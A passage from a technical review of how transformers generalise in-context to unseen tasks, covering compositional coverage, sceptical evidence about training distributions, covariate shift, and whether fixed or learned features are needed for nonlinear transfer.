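In the most informative experiment, the researchers chose which tasks to leave out of training. They used ten-bit inputs with three secret positions, which gives 120 tasks. When they removed every task that contained both position 4 and position 6, the transformer got 96.2% on the excluded tasks. When they instead removed only the tasks that used position 5 at the second step, it got 45.6% on those tasks, no better than guessing.

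The number of training tasks can't explain such a large difference. The first test leaves 112 tasks, and the second leaves 100 if the positions are in increasing order, as in the paper's examples. The tests differ in how well training covers individual steps. After the first removal, training still includes 4 and 6 at every step, but never together. After the second, training never includes position 5 at the second step. It does include position 5 at other steps, but this didn't help.

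This suggests that transfer requires training to include each option at the step where the new task uses it, but not the full combination. A reasonably large random sample of training tasks nearly always meets this condition, so tests on randomly held-out tasks can make transfer look more reliable than it is.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) varied the coverage gradually. Their transformers applied sequences of functions to short strings. The prompt named the functions, so the model didn't have to infer them from examples. Accuracy on new sequences fell steadily as the functions' positions at test time became less like those in training, even when the model wrote out every step. So how often an option appears at a given step matters, as well as whether it appears there at all.

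The same experiments show that a new combination isn't always a new task. Sorting a string and then taking its most frequent letter gives the same result as taking the letter first and then sorting that single letter. Transformers that gave only the final answer did well mainly when training had included an equivalent sequence of operations. When Pruthi and colleagues built the sequences from random lookup tables, so that no two were equivalent, these models got every new sequence wrong, while models that wrote out the steps remained almost perfect. The parity results avoid this problem because different sets of secret positions always define different functions.

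### One circuit for variables and numbers

The mechanistic study *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) suggests that the coverage condition has exceptions. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", with 12 variables and addition modulo 59. During training, some variables never appeared first in the sum and others never appeared second. The model was still 99.6% accurate when variables appeared in their excluded positions. Training also excluded about 30% of all pairs of numbers, whether written directly or assigned to variables, and the model added these pairs with 99.4% accuracy.

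The model solves the problems with two components. One is a version of the induction head from the Markov chain experiments, which looks up a variable's number by matching the variable's name. The other, the final feed-forward component, adds the two numbers in the same way whether they came from variables or were written directly in the sum. Exoo and colleagues tested this second component alone by giving it the internal signals for two numbers, and it produced the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs. This is better evidence than a probe because it shows that the component can do the addition by itself.

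The name-matching works in much the same way wherever a variable appears in the sum, which may be why the model could handle variables in positions excluded from its training. The model first learned to add plain numbers, then learned to look up variables after about 5,300 steps. It learned to handle one variable in its excluded position only between steps 14,500 and 16,000, having failed completely before then. An earlier test would have shown a gap like the one in the parity experiment. Longer training might have closed the parity gap too, although parity may be harder because a model doesn't have to store position 5 in the same way for every step.

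Exoo and colleagues also address training, which the theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues leaves out. They proved that, in a simplified model that can already add, a single gradient step on sums with one variable produces mainly the name-matching the model needs. But the study is less informative about in-context learning, because the prompt states each variable's value and the model has no rule to infer from examples.

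### Learning the parts from the same prompt

In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (Lee, Lampinen and colleagues, 2025), the model has to infer the parts of each task from examples. Each task has two hidden numbers, a and b, and the full function is b raised to the power aˣ, modulo 59. A typical prompt starts with ten examples of aˣ and ten of bˣ, followed by four of the full function. Training included every value of a and b, but only 80% of the pairs.

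On unseen pairs, the model could usually answer the first question about the full function, before seeing any examples of that function. To do this, it had to work out a from the examples it had seen and use it in a slightly different calculation, rather than just feed one answer into the next function. Those examples show the remainder of aˣ after division by 59, but the exponent in the full function depends on the remainder after division by 58. If a is 2 and x is 6, then aˣ is 64, and the two remainders are 5 and 6.

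Lee and colleagues used linear probes to read the intermediate values from the model's middle layers. They also gave the model examples of the parts for one pair (a, b), followed by examples of the full function for another pair. The model failed on the second pair, even with more examples of the full function. It was evidently relying on the parts it had seen earlier in the prompt.

For comparison, other models were trained on prompts that contained 24 examples of the full function alone, with the simpler functions in separate prompts. These models also solved most unseen pairs, though with more errors, and probes found much weaker traces of the intermediate values. So a model can solve an unseen combination without working through its parts, and its success does not prove that it composes.

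A model can also do some of both. With four examples of each part and 16 of the full function, the intermediate values were easy to read at the first question about the full function and much harder after that. Such a model seems to combine the parts when it has no examples of the full function, and to rely more on those examples once it has them. In the test with mismatched pairs, it improved slightly as it saw more examples of the full function.

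## The sceptical view

In most of the successful tests so far, the new task belonged to the family used in training or combined parts that training had included. A sceptic can accept these results and still doubt that transformers learn new tasks in any broad sense. On this view, training gives the network a method for each family of tasks in its training data, and the examples in the prompt only select a method and set its coefficients. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes GPT-2 models in similar terms. On unfamiliar functions, the models behaved as if they were fitting a kind of function they had trained on, and they tended to use whichever kind gave a low error.

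### Choosing between trained families

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni gave early evidence for this view in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023). They trained transformers with 9.5 million parameters on about a billion prompts, each using a function from one of two families. In one mixture, half the prompts used linear functions with 20 non-zero coefficients and half used linear functions with only two. Sixteen examples are too few to determine 20 coefficients but enough to find two, so with short prompts the model has to identify the family before it can use the better method.

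The model trained on both families did about as well on each as a model trained on that family alone. Changing the proportions of the mixture made little difference, so having to choose between the families barely reduced the model's accuracy. Models trained on one family did badly on the other, even though both families are linear.

When a function had between three and seven non-zero coefficients, the mixed model did not clearly choose one family. Its predictions fell between those of the two single-family models. Bayes' rule would not produce this blend, because a few noise-free examples are enough to rule out every function with only two non-zero coefficients. The mixed model still performed as well as the others on these functions.

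### Functions between the families

The blending suggested that a transformer might combine the families of functions it was trained on more generally. To test this, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained a model on straight lines and cosine curves in one dimension. It fitted each kind well. When the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a cosine, its predictions were reasonable only if one of the two dominated. Otherwise they were erratic and did not follow the examples.

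A second test used cosines of unusual frequency. The training frequencies averaged 1, and only about 100 of the billion prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled fairly rare frequencies, but its predictions broke down for frequencies that training had hardly included. The researchers concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on a general ability to learn.

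This failure is less surprising than the successes described earlier, because the predictor that best fits a mixture of lines and cosines gives their sums a probability of zero. Similarly, *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 textbook on deep learning theory, notes that if training rarely includes the region between two families, a model has little evidence for which method to use there. In the finite-pool experiments, by contrast, one method works for every task in the pool and every new task. The results are compatible because moving to another family is a different test from moving within one.

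The distinction doesn't explain every result. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on multiples of three cosines, never on sums, yet the models predicted the sums accurately. One reason may be that the cosines had fixed frequencies, so fitting any sum of them is an ordinary linear regression with three coefficients, whereas fitting a line plus a cosine of unknown frequency is a harder, nonlinear problem. But this can't be the whole reason, because a larger study also used fixed frequencies and found that the model usually failed on sums.

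### Three levels of generalisation

That study comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, a different group from the one that analysed linear attention. They separate three levels of generalisation:

- **Within a task.** The model trains on some multiples of sin x and meets a new multiple. (They use "task" for a whole family of functions.)
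- **Within a problem.** The model trains on single curves and on at least one kind of combination, such as sin x plus sin 2x, and then meets another combination.
- **Between problems.** The model trains only on single curves and then meets combinations.

They trained two GPT-2 models from scratch on multiples of sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. One model also trained on multiples of sin 3x, and the other on weighted sums of sin x and sin 2x, so both had five families of functions and the same number of training samples. The table gives the average squared error after 30 to 39 examples.

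| Test functions | No sums in training | One kind of sum in training |
|---|---|---|
| Single curves | 0.00002 | 0.00004 |
| sin x and cos x | 0.0017 | 0.0027 |
| sin x and cos 2x | 0.061 | 0.0002 |
| cos x and sin 2x | 0.047 | 0.0053 |
| All four curves | 0.184 | 0.0007 |

On the six kinds of sum that neither model had trained on, the first model's average error was 0.051 and the second's was 0.0017. On the sum of all four curves, the first model's error was about half that of random guessing.

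Zhang and colleagues conclude that transformers generalise well within a task or a problem but not from one problem to another. The first model supports the sceptical view, but the second counts against the strict form of that view because it succeeded on the sum of all four curves, where a model that could only choose one of its five training families would fail. Training on one kind of sum evidently taught it something about adding curves in general.

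Products of curves gave a weaker version of the same result. On the product of all four curves, which no model had trained on, the error was 0.051 when training included no products, 0.0099 with one kind and 0.0070 with four. Most of the gain came from adding the first kind. The paper's averages show a steeper improvement, but they include products the models had trained on.

Composition, where one function is applied to the output of another, was harder still. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-3, a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, to fit compositions of functions such as |x| and x². Despite that earlier training, it could learn new compositions from examples only if the fine-tuning data had included other compositions.

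### Tool use and translation

The same group looked for this pattern in more practical problems. In the first, a language model had to call APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 either on requests that need a single tool or on a mix of single-tool and multi-tool requests, with the same total number of samples. The test requests used tool combinations that appeared in neither training set.

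The model trained on single tools got 24.1% of requests for several tools right without examples and 26.3% with 16 examples in the prompt. The model trained on mixed data got 29.0% right without examples and 32.0% with them. With examples, it also did slightly better on single-tool requests, at 30.9% against 29.8%.

These results are more informative about training than about in-context learning. Mixed training gave an advantage of 4.9 percentage points before the model received any examples, and the examples increased it by only 0.8 points.

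In the translation test, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on English and German text, then trained versions of it to translate. The new task was to translate sentences that mixed the two languages. One version had practised translating mixed sentences into German but not into English. With examples in the prompt, it scored 37.7 BLEU on translating mixed sentences into English, against 34.7 for a version trained only on German-to-English translation. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The examples added about 2.0 points to the first version's score and 1.4 to the second's.

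On ordinary German-to-English translation with examples, the mixed version did worse than the specialised one, scoring 24.4 against 26.7. The paper's advice to train on mixed data even for a simple target task therefore fits its tool-use results better than its translation results.

### Least squares outside a subspace

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) challenge the idea that transformers learn a general method, even for linear regression, in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. They trained GPT-2-style transformers on noise-free linear functions of 20 variables, with 40 examples per prompt. In one experiment, all the training inputs came from a random ten-dimensional subspace, and in another, all the task vectors did. They tested the models in that subspace, in the ten dimensions at right angles to it, and in the full space.

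With enough examples, least squares works in all three cases. The transformers did well inside the training subspace and badly outside it. As the researchers moved the inputs further out of the subspace, the error rose gradually. It also differed from the error of least squares applied only to the part of each input inside the subspace, so the transformers weren't simply ignoring the part outside it.

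Kwon and colleagues also found that a transformer trained on restricted task vectors fails on tasks outside their span. This failure rules out the claim that a transformer trained on linear functions runs ordinary least squares whatever its training data. But the model also solved unseen tasks inside the span, so the failure doesn't show that it picks from a list of stored tasks.

Hill and colleagues add that even on familiar prompts, the transformers' error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares when the prompt had more than 20 examples. Liu, Grogan and colleagues report a similar gap in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* Their transformers' error stopped falling at about 0.00001, nine orders of magnitude above that of gradient descent. This matters for scientific computing, but it is weak evidence about transfer, because a model with an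 error of 0.00001 has still identified the task. Least squares is also exact on noise-free data, apart from rounding, and the ridge regression that Hill and colleagues used for comparison fell equally far short of it.

Another experiment shows that the method a transformer learns depends on its training data. On noise-free prompts, a transformer trained with noisy answers performed much like ridge regression and worse than a transformer trained without noise, because it still used the method it had learned for noisy data.

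### The spectral signature

To find out why the models failed outside the subspace, Hill and colleagues examined the vectors that the network produces just before its answer. For each prompt, they collected these vectors from all input positions and calculated the directions in which the vectors varied most. On prompts like those in training, two directions accounted for most of the variation, and they were almost the same from one prompt to the next. The researchers call this stable pair a spectral signature. On prompts from outside the subspace, the variation was spread over more directions, which changed from prompt to prompt.

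The signature is good at detecting prompts from outside the training subspace. The researchers measured how closely each prompt's two main directions matched the usual ones and defined a range meant to include 95% of familiar prompts. About 94% of new prompts from the training subspace fell within it, compared with 19% of prompts from the dimensions at right angles to that subspace. For a transformer trained on the full space, the figures were 91% and 93%. Prompts that matched the signature more closely had lower errors.

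This ties the model's behaviour to its training data, but it doesn't explain the failure. The vectors come from the last step before the answer, so a disturbance there could result from an earlier failure. The signature also appears on new tasks as long as the prompts resemble those in training. It therefore marks where the model's method works, which is consistent with a general method that has limits. Hill and colleagues acknowledge they don't yet know how the signature arises during training.

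### When coefficients leave the training range

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found that transformers can fail even when no direction is missing from the training tasks. They trained transformers on polynomials with coefficients and inputs between −1 and 1, then tested them with a wider range of coefficients but the same range of inputs. For straight lines, the error in the training range was about 0.002% of the error from always answering zero. It rose to about 2% when the coefficient range doubled, 15% when it tripled and 61% when it was ten times as wide. Standard polynomial regression stays exact in every case.

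The architecture is part of the cause. Transformers usually rescale the final vector to a standard size before the last layer turns it into an answer. Naim and colleagues proved that this limits how large the answer can be, whatever the prompt contains. A model trained without the final rescaling also failed on large coefficients, so this limit isn't the only problem. The researchers think attention contributes by concentrating on a few examples when the prompt is unfamiliar.

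In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, tripling the length of the task vectors did far less damage. That paper used Gaussian tasks and inputs, which have no sharp upper limit, so training probably included more unusually large answers. The difference suggests that where the breakdown occurs depends on the training distribution, even if the architecture makes some breakdown unavoidable.

### Whether more diverse training would help

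One reply to the sceptics is that their training data were too narrow. The experiments of Goddard and colleagues support this, because their models succeeded across the sphere after training on a wide cap but not after training on a narrow one. Anyone who had tested only narrow caps would have reached a sceptical conclusion. Hill and colleagues trained their models on extremely narrow data, in which the tasks or inputs did not vary in half the dimensions. In the experiments on sums of curves, adding a single kind of sum to the training data removed most of the error.

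The reply works less well for the polynomial experiments. Naim and colleagues also tried a wider training range, longer training and several other changes. These altered the size of the errors, but a sharp breakdown remained. They then rescaled the answers in each prompt to a standard size and reversed the scaling afterwards. This should have kept the answers within the range seen in training, but the breakdown persisted.

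Broader training can also have drawbacks. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) derives a trade-off for training distributions with heavier tails, meaning more frequent extreme cases. Heavier tails help a model identify the right task when the test distribution shifts, but they make it generalise less well when training data are limited.

The sceptics' evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than their original one. Transformers can do more than choose among the families of functions they were trained on, but their ability to handle a new kind of function depends heavily on whether training included something similar. None of these studies found a transformer that had learned a method of regression independent of its training distribution.

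### Unfamiliar inputs

Some of the failures above are cases of covariate shift, where the inputs change rather than the task.

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, isolated this case. They trained transformers on linear functions of ten variables, with inputs centred on zero, and then moved the centre of every coordinate to 2 or 4 while keeping the distribution of tasks the same. For comparison, they trained a simpler network that processes each example separately, averages the results and combines the average with the query.

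On familiar inputs, the transformers came closer to least squares than the simpler network did. When the inputs were centred at 2, the transformers' accuracy declined fairly gently, while the simpler network became erratic. When they were centred at 4, both kinds of model failed. A model's accuracy on familiar inputs didn't predict its accuracy on shifted ones.

The smaller shift, which the researchers call mild, is large in ten dimensions. A typical shifted input has a squared length of about 50, compared with 10 in training, and only about one training input in four million is that long. A prompt of only such inputs would practically never occur in training. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz point out that the training loss doesn't determine performance on prompts outside the training distribution, so this performance depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

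### Chance-level error in a familiar space

A model can fail even when the inputs are no larger. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, analyse a single layer of softmax attention whose inputs always come from a fixed set of K vectors, v₁ to v_K. The vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. Every prompt has a new linear rule, so unfamiliar tasks don't explain the failure. The layer learns to attend to examples with the same input as the query and to repeat their answer.

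At test time, the inputs come from another set of K vectors, also of length one and at right angles. Suppose both sets span the same space. For a query u, the attention score of an example with input u′ is then

score = c · [ uᵀu′ − (uᵀv̄)(u′ᵀv̄) ], where v̄ = (v₁ + … + v_K)/√K

Training sets the positive number c, and v̄ points in the direction of the average training input. The first term in the brackets gives higher scores to examples that match the query. The second term cancels this effect along v̄. If the query is exactly v̄, every score is zero, and the layer gives all the examples equal attention.

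With two training vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average direction is about (0.71, 0.71). Suppose the new inputs are this vector and (0.71, −0.71), and their correct answers are 3 and −1. For the first query, both scores are zero, so the layer answers 1, the average of the two correct answers. For the second, the matching example gets a score of c and the other gets zero, so the layer answers correctly if c is large. The layer can therefore fail on a new input even when that input lies in the space spanned by the training vectors.

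This happens because all the training inputs have the same component along v̄. That component never helps to tell them apart, so training doesn't teach the layer to use it. Small shifts do little harm, but when the new inputs are at right angles to the whole training space, the layer has learned nothing about any of them, and every query gets equal attention.

A simulation with four vectors in eight dimensions matched the formula. Deng and colleagues also tested BERT, an older language model, on classifying pairs of sentences. The error rose and fell with the size of the shift roughly as their theory predicts. But BERT was acting as an ordinary classifier, so these tests are only indirect evidence about learning from examples in a prompt.

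The theory is also limited because its chance-level result depends on how training starts. The formula applies to a layer that initially favours no direction, but Li, Wang and colleagues, in their proof about reusable features, started with attention that slightly favours similar inputs. Training would not remove such a bias along v̄, because the bias does not affect the training loss, so the layer could still do better than chance.

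## Whether the model must learn features

Turnbull and Simon call feature learning inessential to in-context learning, while the feature-learning account treats learned representations as the source of transfer. How far apart these positions are depends on what "a model must learn features" means. It could be any of three claims:

- A model with fixed features can't solve unseen tasks of any kind.
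- A model with fixed features can solve unseen linear tasks but not unseen nonlinear ones.
- A model with fixed features can solve both, but needs more training data or longer prompts.

The random-feature models solved new linear tasks, so fixed features can transfer. Turnbull and Simon accept that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient. It is still an open question whether fixed features can transfer to new nonlinear tasks.

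### Nonlinearity without feature learning

Most of the relevant studies use single-index tasks, in which a curve f bends the output of a linear function:

y = f(βᵀx) + noise

The direction β changes from prompt to prompt. With Gaussian inputs, f is the sum of a constant, a linear part and a nonlinear part that is uncorrelated with both.

Linear attention learns only the straight-line part of f. Letey, Lu and colleagues calculated in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) that the rest of f acts like extra noise, which leaves an error that more training prompts or tasks can't remove. If f has no straight-line part, as with f(u) = u², linear attention learns nothing about the task. Extra layers don't help, since *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that on nonlinear tasks no stack of linear-attention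 layers predicts better than linear least squares.

A model for these tasks therefore needs a nonlinear part, such as a feed-forward layer. But that part could keep random or hand-chosen weights throughout training, so the need for nonlinearity does not imply that the model must learn features.

### A kernel learner against a feature learner

The most direct comparison is the one by Gu and colleagues, who gave two models the same single-index tasks. The inputs had 32 dimensions, and the curve was roughly

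f(u) = 0.87u + 0.35(u² − 1)

The straight-line part accounts for 75% of the variation in the answers and the curved part for 25%.

The kernel learner's fixed map turns each input into 559 features, 32 linear and 527 quadratic. Training adjusts only the attention matrix, which has 559² (about 312,000) entries.

The feature learner applies linear attention to the raw inputs, using a matrix with 32² = 1,024 entries. This produces a single number u, which estimates βᵀx_query up to scale. A small network learns a curve that maps u to the answer. Training fits the attention matrix first and then the curve.

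Gu and colleagues predicted both models' errors with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for calculating the average behaviour of large random systems. The method isn't rigorous, but its predictions closely matched the experiments. The table gives the squared errors for a pool of 24 training tasks and prompts of 1,024 examples. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

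| Training prompts | Feature learner, training tasks | Kernel learner, training tasks | Feature learner, new tasks | Kernel learner, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.421 | 0.675 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.046 | 0.037 | 0.354 | 0.657 |
| Unlimited (predicted) | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.357 | 0.671 |

With enough prompts, the kernel learner's extra weights let it fit the 24 training tasks more closely, but it remains much worse on new ones. This is probably because, as Lu and colleagues found for linear tasks, a model has to train on tasks that vary in every direction. The 24 tasks span 24 of the 32 dimensions in the raw inputs. The kernel learner represents each task by 559 coefficients, so the same tasks span at most 24 of 559 dimensions.

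### Where each learner wins

Each model's error peaks when the number of training prompts is close to the number of entries in its attention matrix, about 1,000 for the feature learner and 312,000 for the kernel learner. Between these peaks, the feature learner is clearly better. The kernel learner does better on new tasks only when there are so few prompts that the feature learner is near its peak. The kernel learner's advantage on training tasks disappears as the pool grows.

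The two models also need different prompt lengths. Gu and colleagues proved that, with unlimited training tasks and prompts, the kernel learner needs about dᵏ examples to recover the degree-k part of the curve, where d is the dimension of the inputs. The feature learner needs a number proportional to d to recover all the parts together. If the dimension doubles, the kernel learner needs four times as many examples for a quadratic part and eight times as many for a cubic one, while the feature learner needs twice as many.

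This happens because the kernel learner estimates its 559 coefficients separately, even though the 32 numbers in β determine all of them. The feature learner learned the curve in training, so it estimates only the direction from the prompt. With 1,024 examples and the other sizes used in the experiment, the proved formulas give an error of about 0.05 for the feature learner and 0.20 for the kernel learner. The kernel learner would need about 10,000 examples to reach 0.05.

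The feature learner can do worse when test prompts differ in length from training prompts. Its learned curve accounts for the amount of error in u at the training length, and this amount changes with length. Longer test prompts always help the kernel learner but don't always help the feature learner. If the lengths differ enough, the kernel learner can do better than the feature learner. It can also do better when training and test prompts are both very long, because its fixed features contain the curve exactly.

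These formulas are evidence against the claim that nonlinear transfer requires feature learning. As prompts get longer, the kernel learner's error on new tasks falls to zero, even though its features never change. But it succeeds because Gu and colleagues chose features that could express the curve. Without the quadratic terms in those features, the error would be at least 0.25, however much data the model had.

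The feature learner's design also suits the problem, because it passes one number through one curve, as the tasks do. It can find the direction only if f has a straight-line part, so Gu and colleagues exclude curves without one. Neither model can express the memorising predictor, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model with fixed features would learn a general method first and then lose it.

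### Frozen features after attention

The comparison also changes both whether the features are learned and the order of the computation. The kernel learner applies fixed features to each input before attention combines the examples, while the feature learner has its nonlinear part after attention. The difference in prompt length may come from this order rather than from feature learning.

A model could instead apply a fixed nonlinear layer after attention. For the quadratic curve above, the feature learner's answer is roughly a quadratic function of u, which is a weighted sum of products of numbers in the prompt. A wide enough layer of random features could approximate the same function and so work with the same short prompts. But it would be harder to train, because a general quadratic function of 1,024 products has about 525,000 coefficients, while the feature learner fits 1,024 weights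 and a simple curve.

In *Asymptotic Study of In-context Learning with Random Transformers through Equivalent Models*, Demir and Doğan (2025) tested a model of this kind, in which linear attention is followed by a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. In one experiment, they used 80-dimensional inputs, 80 examples per prompt, 40 training tasks and 6,400 random units, and measured the error over all possible tasks.

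When the curve was max(0, u), a frozen layer built from the same function had a lower error than linear attention alone for every amount of training data. The advantage became large once the number of examples in a prompt was close to the number of input dimensions. A frozen layer built from tanh, an S-shaped curve, helped little or not at all. When the tasks used tanh, neither layer helped much.

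This is the closest existing test of frozen features on nonlinear tasks, but much of the gain could come from simply predicting the average answer. The function max(0, u) averages about 0.4, and linear attention can't add a constant to its answers. Missing this average adds 0.16 to its squared error, more than the 0.09 due to the curved part. The frozen layer that helped can produce a constant, while the tanh layer can't, because its answer changes sign whenever the query does. Tasks that use tanh average zero and are 93% linear, so they leave little room for improvement. Subtracting the average from the answers beforehand would show how much of the curved part the frozen features capture.

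In a follow-up, *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning*, Demir and Doğan (2025) trained the first layer with a single gradient step. They found that the layer learned useful features only when the task vectors had enough structure, meaning they varied more in some directions than in others. If tasks vary equally in all directions, the layer has no preferred directions to learn.

### Learning a shared subspace

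*Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) also studies single-index tasks, but every β lies in the same r-dimensional subspace, with r much smaller than d. The curve is a polynomial that can change from task to task. The model isn't told the subspace, and a single prompt reveals at most one direction in it.

Their theoretical model passes each input through a feed-forward layer and then applies linear attention. This is the same order as in the kernel learner, except that training also adjusts the features:

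1. The feed-forward weights start in random directions. One large gradient step then moves them towards the shared subspace, because the expected gradient for each unit is mainly the part of its starting direction that lies in that subspace.
2. With these weights fixed, training fits the attention matrix. Attention can then estimate how strongly the answers in a prompt correlate with each of a set of polynomials on the subspace, and use these correlations to predict the query's answer.

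For polynomials of degree P, there are about rᴾ functions to estimate, however large d is, so the number of examples needed depends on r alone. A kernel method that sees only the prompt needs at least about dᴾ examples, and any method that sees only the prompt needs about d.

The proved bound is looser than one would expect from counting the functions. It requires roughly r⁴ᴾ examples, which is less than dᴾ only if r is below the fourth root of d. The amount of training needed still depends on d, because the model has to find the subspace among all the input directions.

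Experiments with a 12-layer GPT-2 model showed the effect at ordinary sizes. With r fixed at 8, the error curves for input dimensions d of 16, 32 and 64 were nearly the same. With d fixed, the model needed more examples as r rose from 2 to 8. It also needed fewer examples than kernel regression or a small neural network fitted to the same prompt, and both got worse as d grew.

These results show that training can shorten the prompts a model needs, but not that the model must learn features to do so. The kernel method in the comparison had no training tasks from which to learn the subspace. A pretrained model with fixed features might learn it, as the linear-attention models of Kwon and colleagues did for linear tasks. Its attention matrix could learn to ignore combinations of features that no training task uses, leaving about rᴾ combinations to estimate. But finding those combinations among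 about dᴾ fixed features could take far more training prompts. Oko and colleagues didn't test such a model.

### Finding features in the prompt

In the model of Oko and colleagues, the features learned in training suit the whole family of tasks and stay the same for every prompt. A transformer can also extract a feature specific to the new task while processing the prompt. Nishikawa, Song and colleagues (2025) proved in *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning* that training can produce a softmax-attention layer that does this for single-index tasks. The layer's output depends on βᵀx_query, even though β is new and the weights are fixed.

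The softmax helps because it applies an exponential to the answers in the prompt. For some curves, the answers correlate only weakly with the direction β, but a nonlinear function of them correlates more strongly. For example, the straight-line part of f(u) = u³ − 3u is zero, so averaging the products yᵢxᵢ gives no information about β. If the answers are cubed first, the average points along β.

Nishikawa and colleagues trained six-layer GPT-2 models on this cubic curve and measured the shortest prompt that gave a sufficiently low error. Its length grew roughly as d to the power 1.13 to 1.16, compared with d³ for kernel methods applied to the prompt. A method that fits a fixed set of functions of each input could not achieve such slow growth. The model could still be using fixed features of the whole prompt, which could include nonlinear functions of the answers, but it might then need an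 enormous amount of training data.

### Attention that computes features

Attention layers can compute the nonlinear features in place of feed-forward layers. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, constructed a transformer that does this. These layers use max(0, u) instead of the softmax, and position markers control which entries of the prompt interact. The layers multiply selected entries together to turn each input x into the powers 1, x, x², x³ and so on. A final layer of linear attention then approximates a least-squares fit using these powers.

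The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the highest power, because repeated multiplication raises the power quickly. A similar two-layer construction with no feed-forward part produces splines, which are functions made of short polynomial pieces. With enough training prompts, the error bound shrinks as 1/n for n examples, apart from the error in approximating the new function by polynomials or splines.

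The construction shows how a transformer could solve new nonlinear tasks using features that are the same for all of them. But Hsu and colleagues set the weights by hand, so it doesn't show that training would find these features. In experiments on degree-four polynomials, trained models with softmax attention did about as well as models with the constructed architecture, and purely linear ones improved more slowly with extra data. The experiments measured only errors, so the trained models may have used different features. The test tasks were also unseen only in a mild sense, because they were new functions drawn from the training distribution.

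### Transfer without attention

In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) asked whether a model needs attention to learn from examples in the prompt. They tested a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feed-forward network, which received the whole prompt as one long list of numbers. They also tested an MLP-Mixer, which alternates between processing the numbers within each item and mixing information across items.

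On eight-dimensional linear regression, plain MLPs and Mixers both came close to the error of ridge regression when trained with enough compute. They also switched from the memorising predictor to ridge regression as the finite pool of training tasks grew, though they needed somewhat more tasks than a transformer. Plain MLPs stopped working on prompts with more than 26 examples, while Mixers handled long prompts well. This is probably because a plain MLP has separate weights for each position and has to learn many times over that the order of the examples doesn't matter.

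In the classification experiments, each prompt contained labelled points from several clusters, and the model had to label another point from one of those clusters. All three architectures learned to use the labels in the prompt, even for new clusters or clusters whose labels had changed since training. Plain MLPs did this on prompts of every length tested.

Transfer on these tasks therefore doesn't require attention or circuits made of attention heads, such as induction heads. But Tong and Pehlevan trained all the layers of their networks, so the networks could learn features. The results provide little evidence about whether a model with frozen features would have succeeded on the same tasks.

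### What the evidence favours

Gu and colleagues' proof shows that fixed features can transfer to new nonlinear tasks. The best-supported claim for learned features is that they reduce the data needed in training, in the prompt or in both. This reduction can be large enough to matter more than whether fixed features can transfer in principle. A kernel learner that needs d³ examples in each prompt is of little use when d is 1,000, because it would need a billion examples, so a transformer that solves such tasks from short prompts has probably learned features.

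The evidence covers a narrow range of tasks, mostly smooth functions of one direction of a Gaussian or similar input. Polynomials are natural fixed features for such tasks, but a poor choice for the modular arithmetic of He and colleagues, where the numbers are arbitrary symbols at the start of training. Learning with fixed features might require far more data there, but none of these studies tested this.

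### An experiment that could decide

A better test would be to train the same transformer on a nonlinear family with and without feature learning. To limit feature learning, researchers could multiply the network's output by a large constant, which keeps the weights close to their starting values, as in the 200-unit example of Simon and colleagues. Varying the constant would give versions ranging from almost no feature learning to a lot. Freezing only the feed-forward layers wouldn't prevent feature learning, because training the attention layers would still change the internal representations.

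Single-index tasks with a known curve f would suit this test because the memorising predictor still has a formula. It is the formula for linear tasks, with f applied to each training task's predictions. The researchers could train every version on the same finite pools and record how many training prompts each version needs before it beats this predictor on new tasks. They would have to repeat the test in several small dimensions, such as four, six and eight, because a model with nearly fixed features could fail in a high dimension just from lack of data.

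If the versions with little feature learning eventually solved new tasks as well as the others, the number of extra prompts they needed would measure how many prompts feature learning saves. If their error on new tasks levelled off well above the others' error, and wider networks didn't lower it, feature learning would be necessary in practice for that transformer and family. A curve with no straight-line part, such as u³ − 3u, would be the most informative one to include because it would be the hardest for fixed features.

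## Whether small-model results hold for language models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from small transformers trained on tasks that researchers chose. Language models are far larger and learn from text that was not written to teach in-context learning. Researchers also disagree about whether the same explanations apply to language models, and that question is harder to settle.

It is hard to test whether the small-model results hold for language models, mainly because outsiders can rarely confirm that a task was absent from the training data, which is mostly unpublished. Publishing the data would only partly help, because a search can find copies of a test question but could miss the same rule in a puzzle, a piece of code or a joke. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, cites evidence that some of language models' strong results on tables can't be distinguished from memorisation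 of the benchmarks. Without a list of training tasks, nobody can calculate the memorising predictor, so the main comparison in the linear-regression experiments can't be made for language models.

### Recognising a task and learning one

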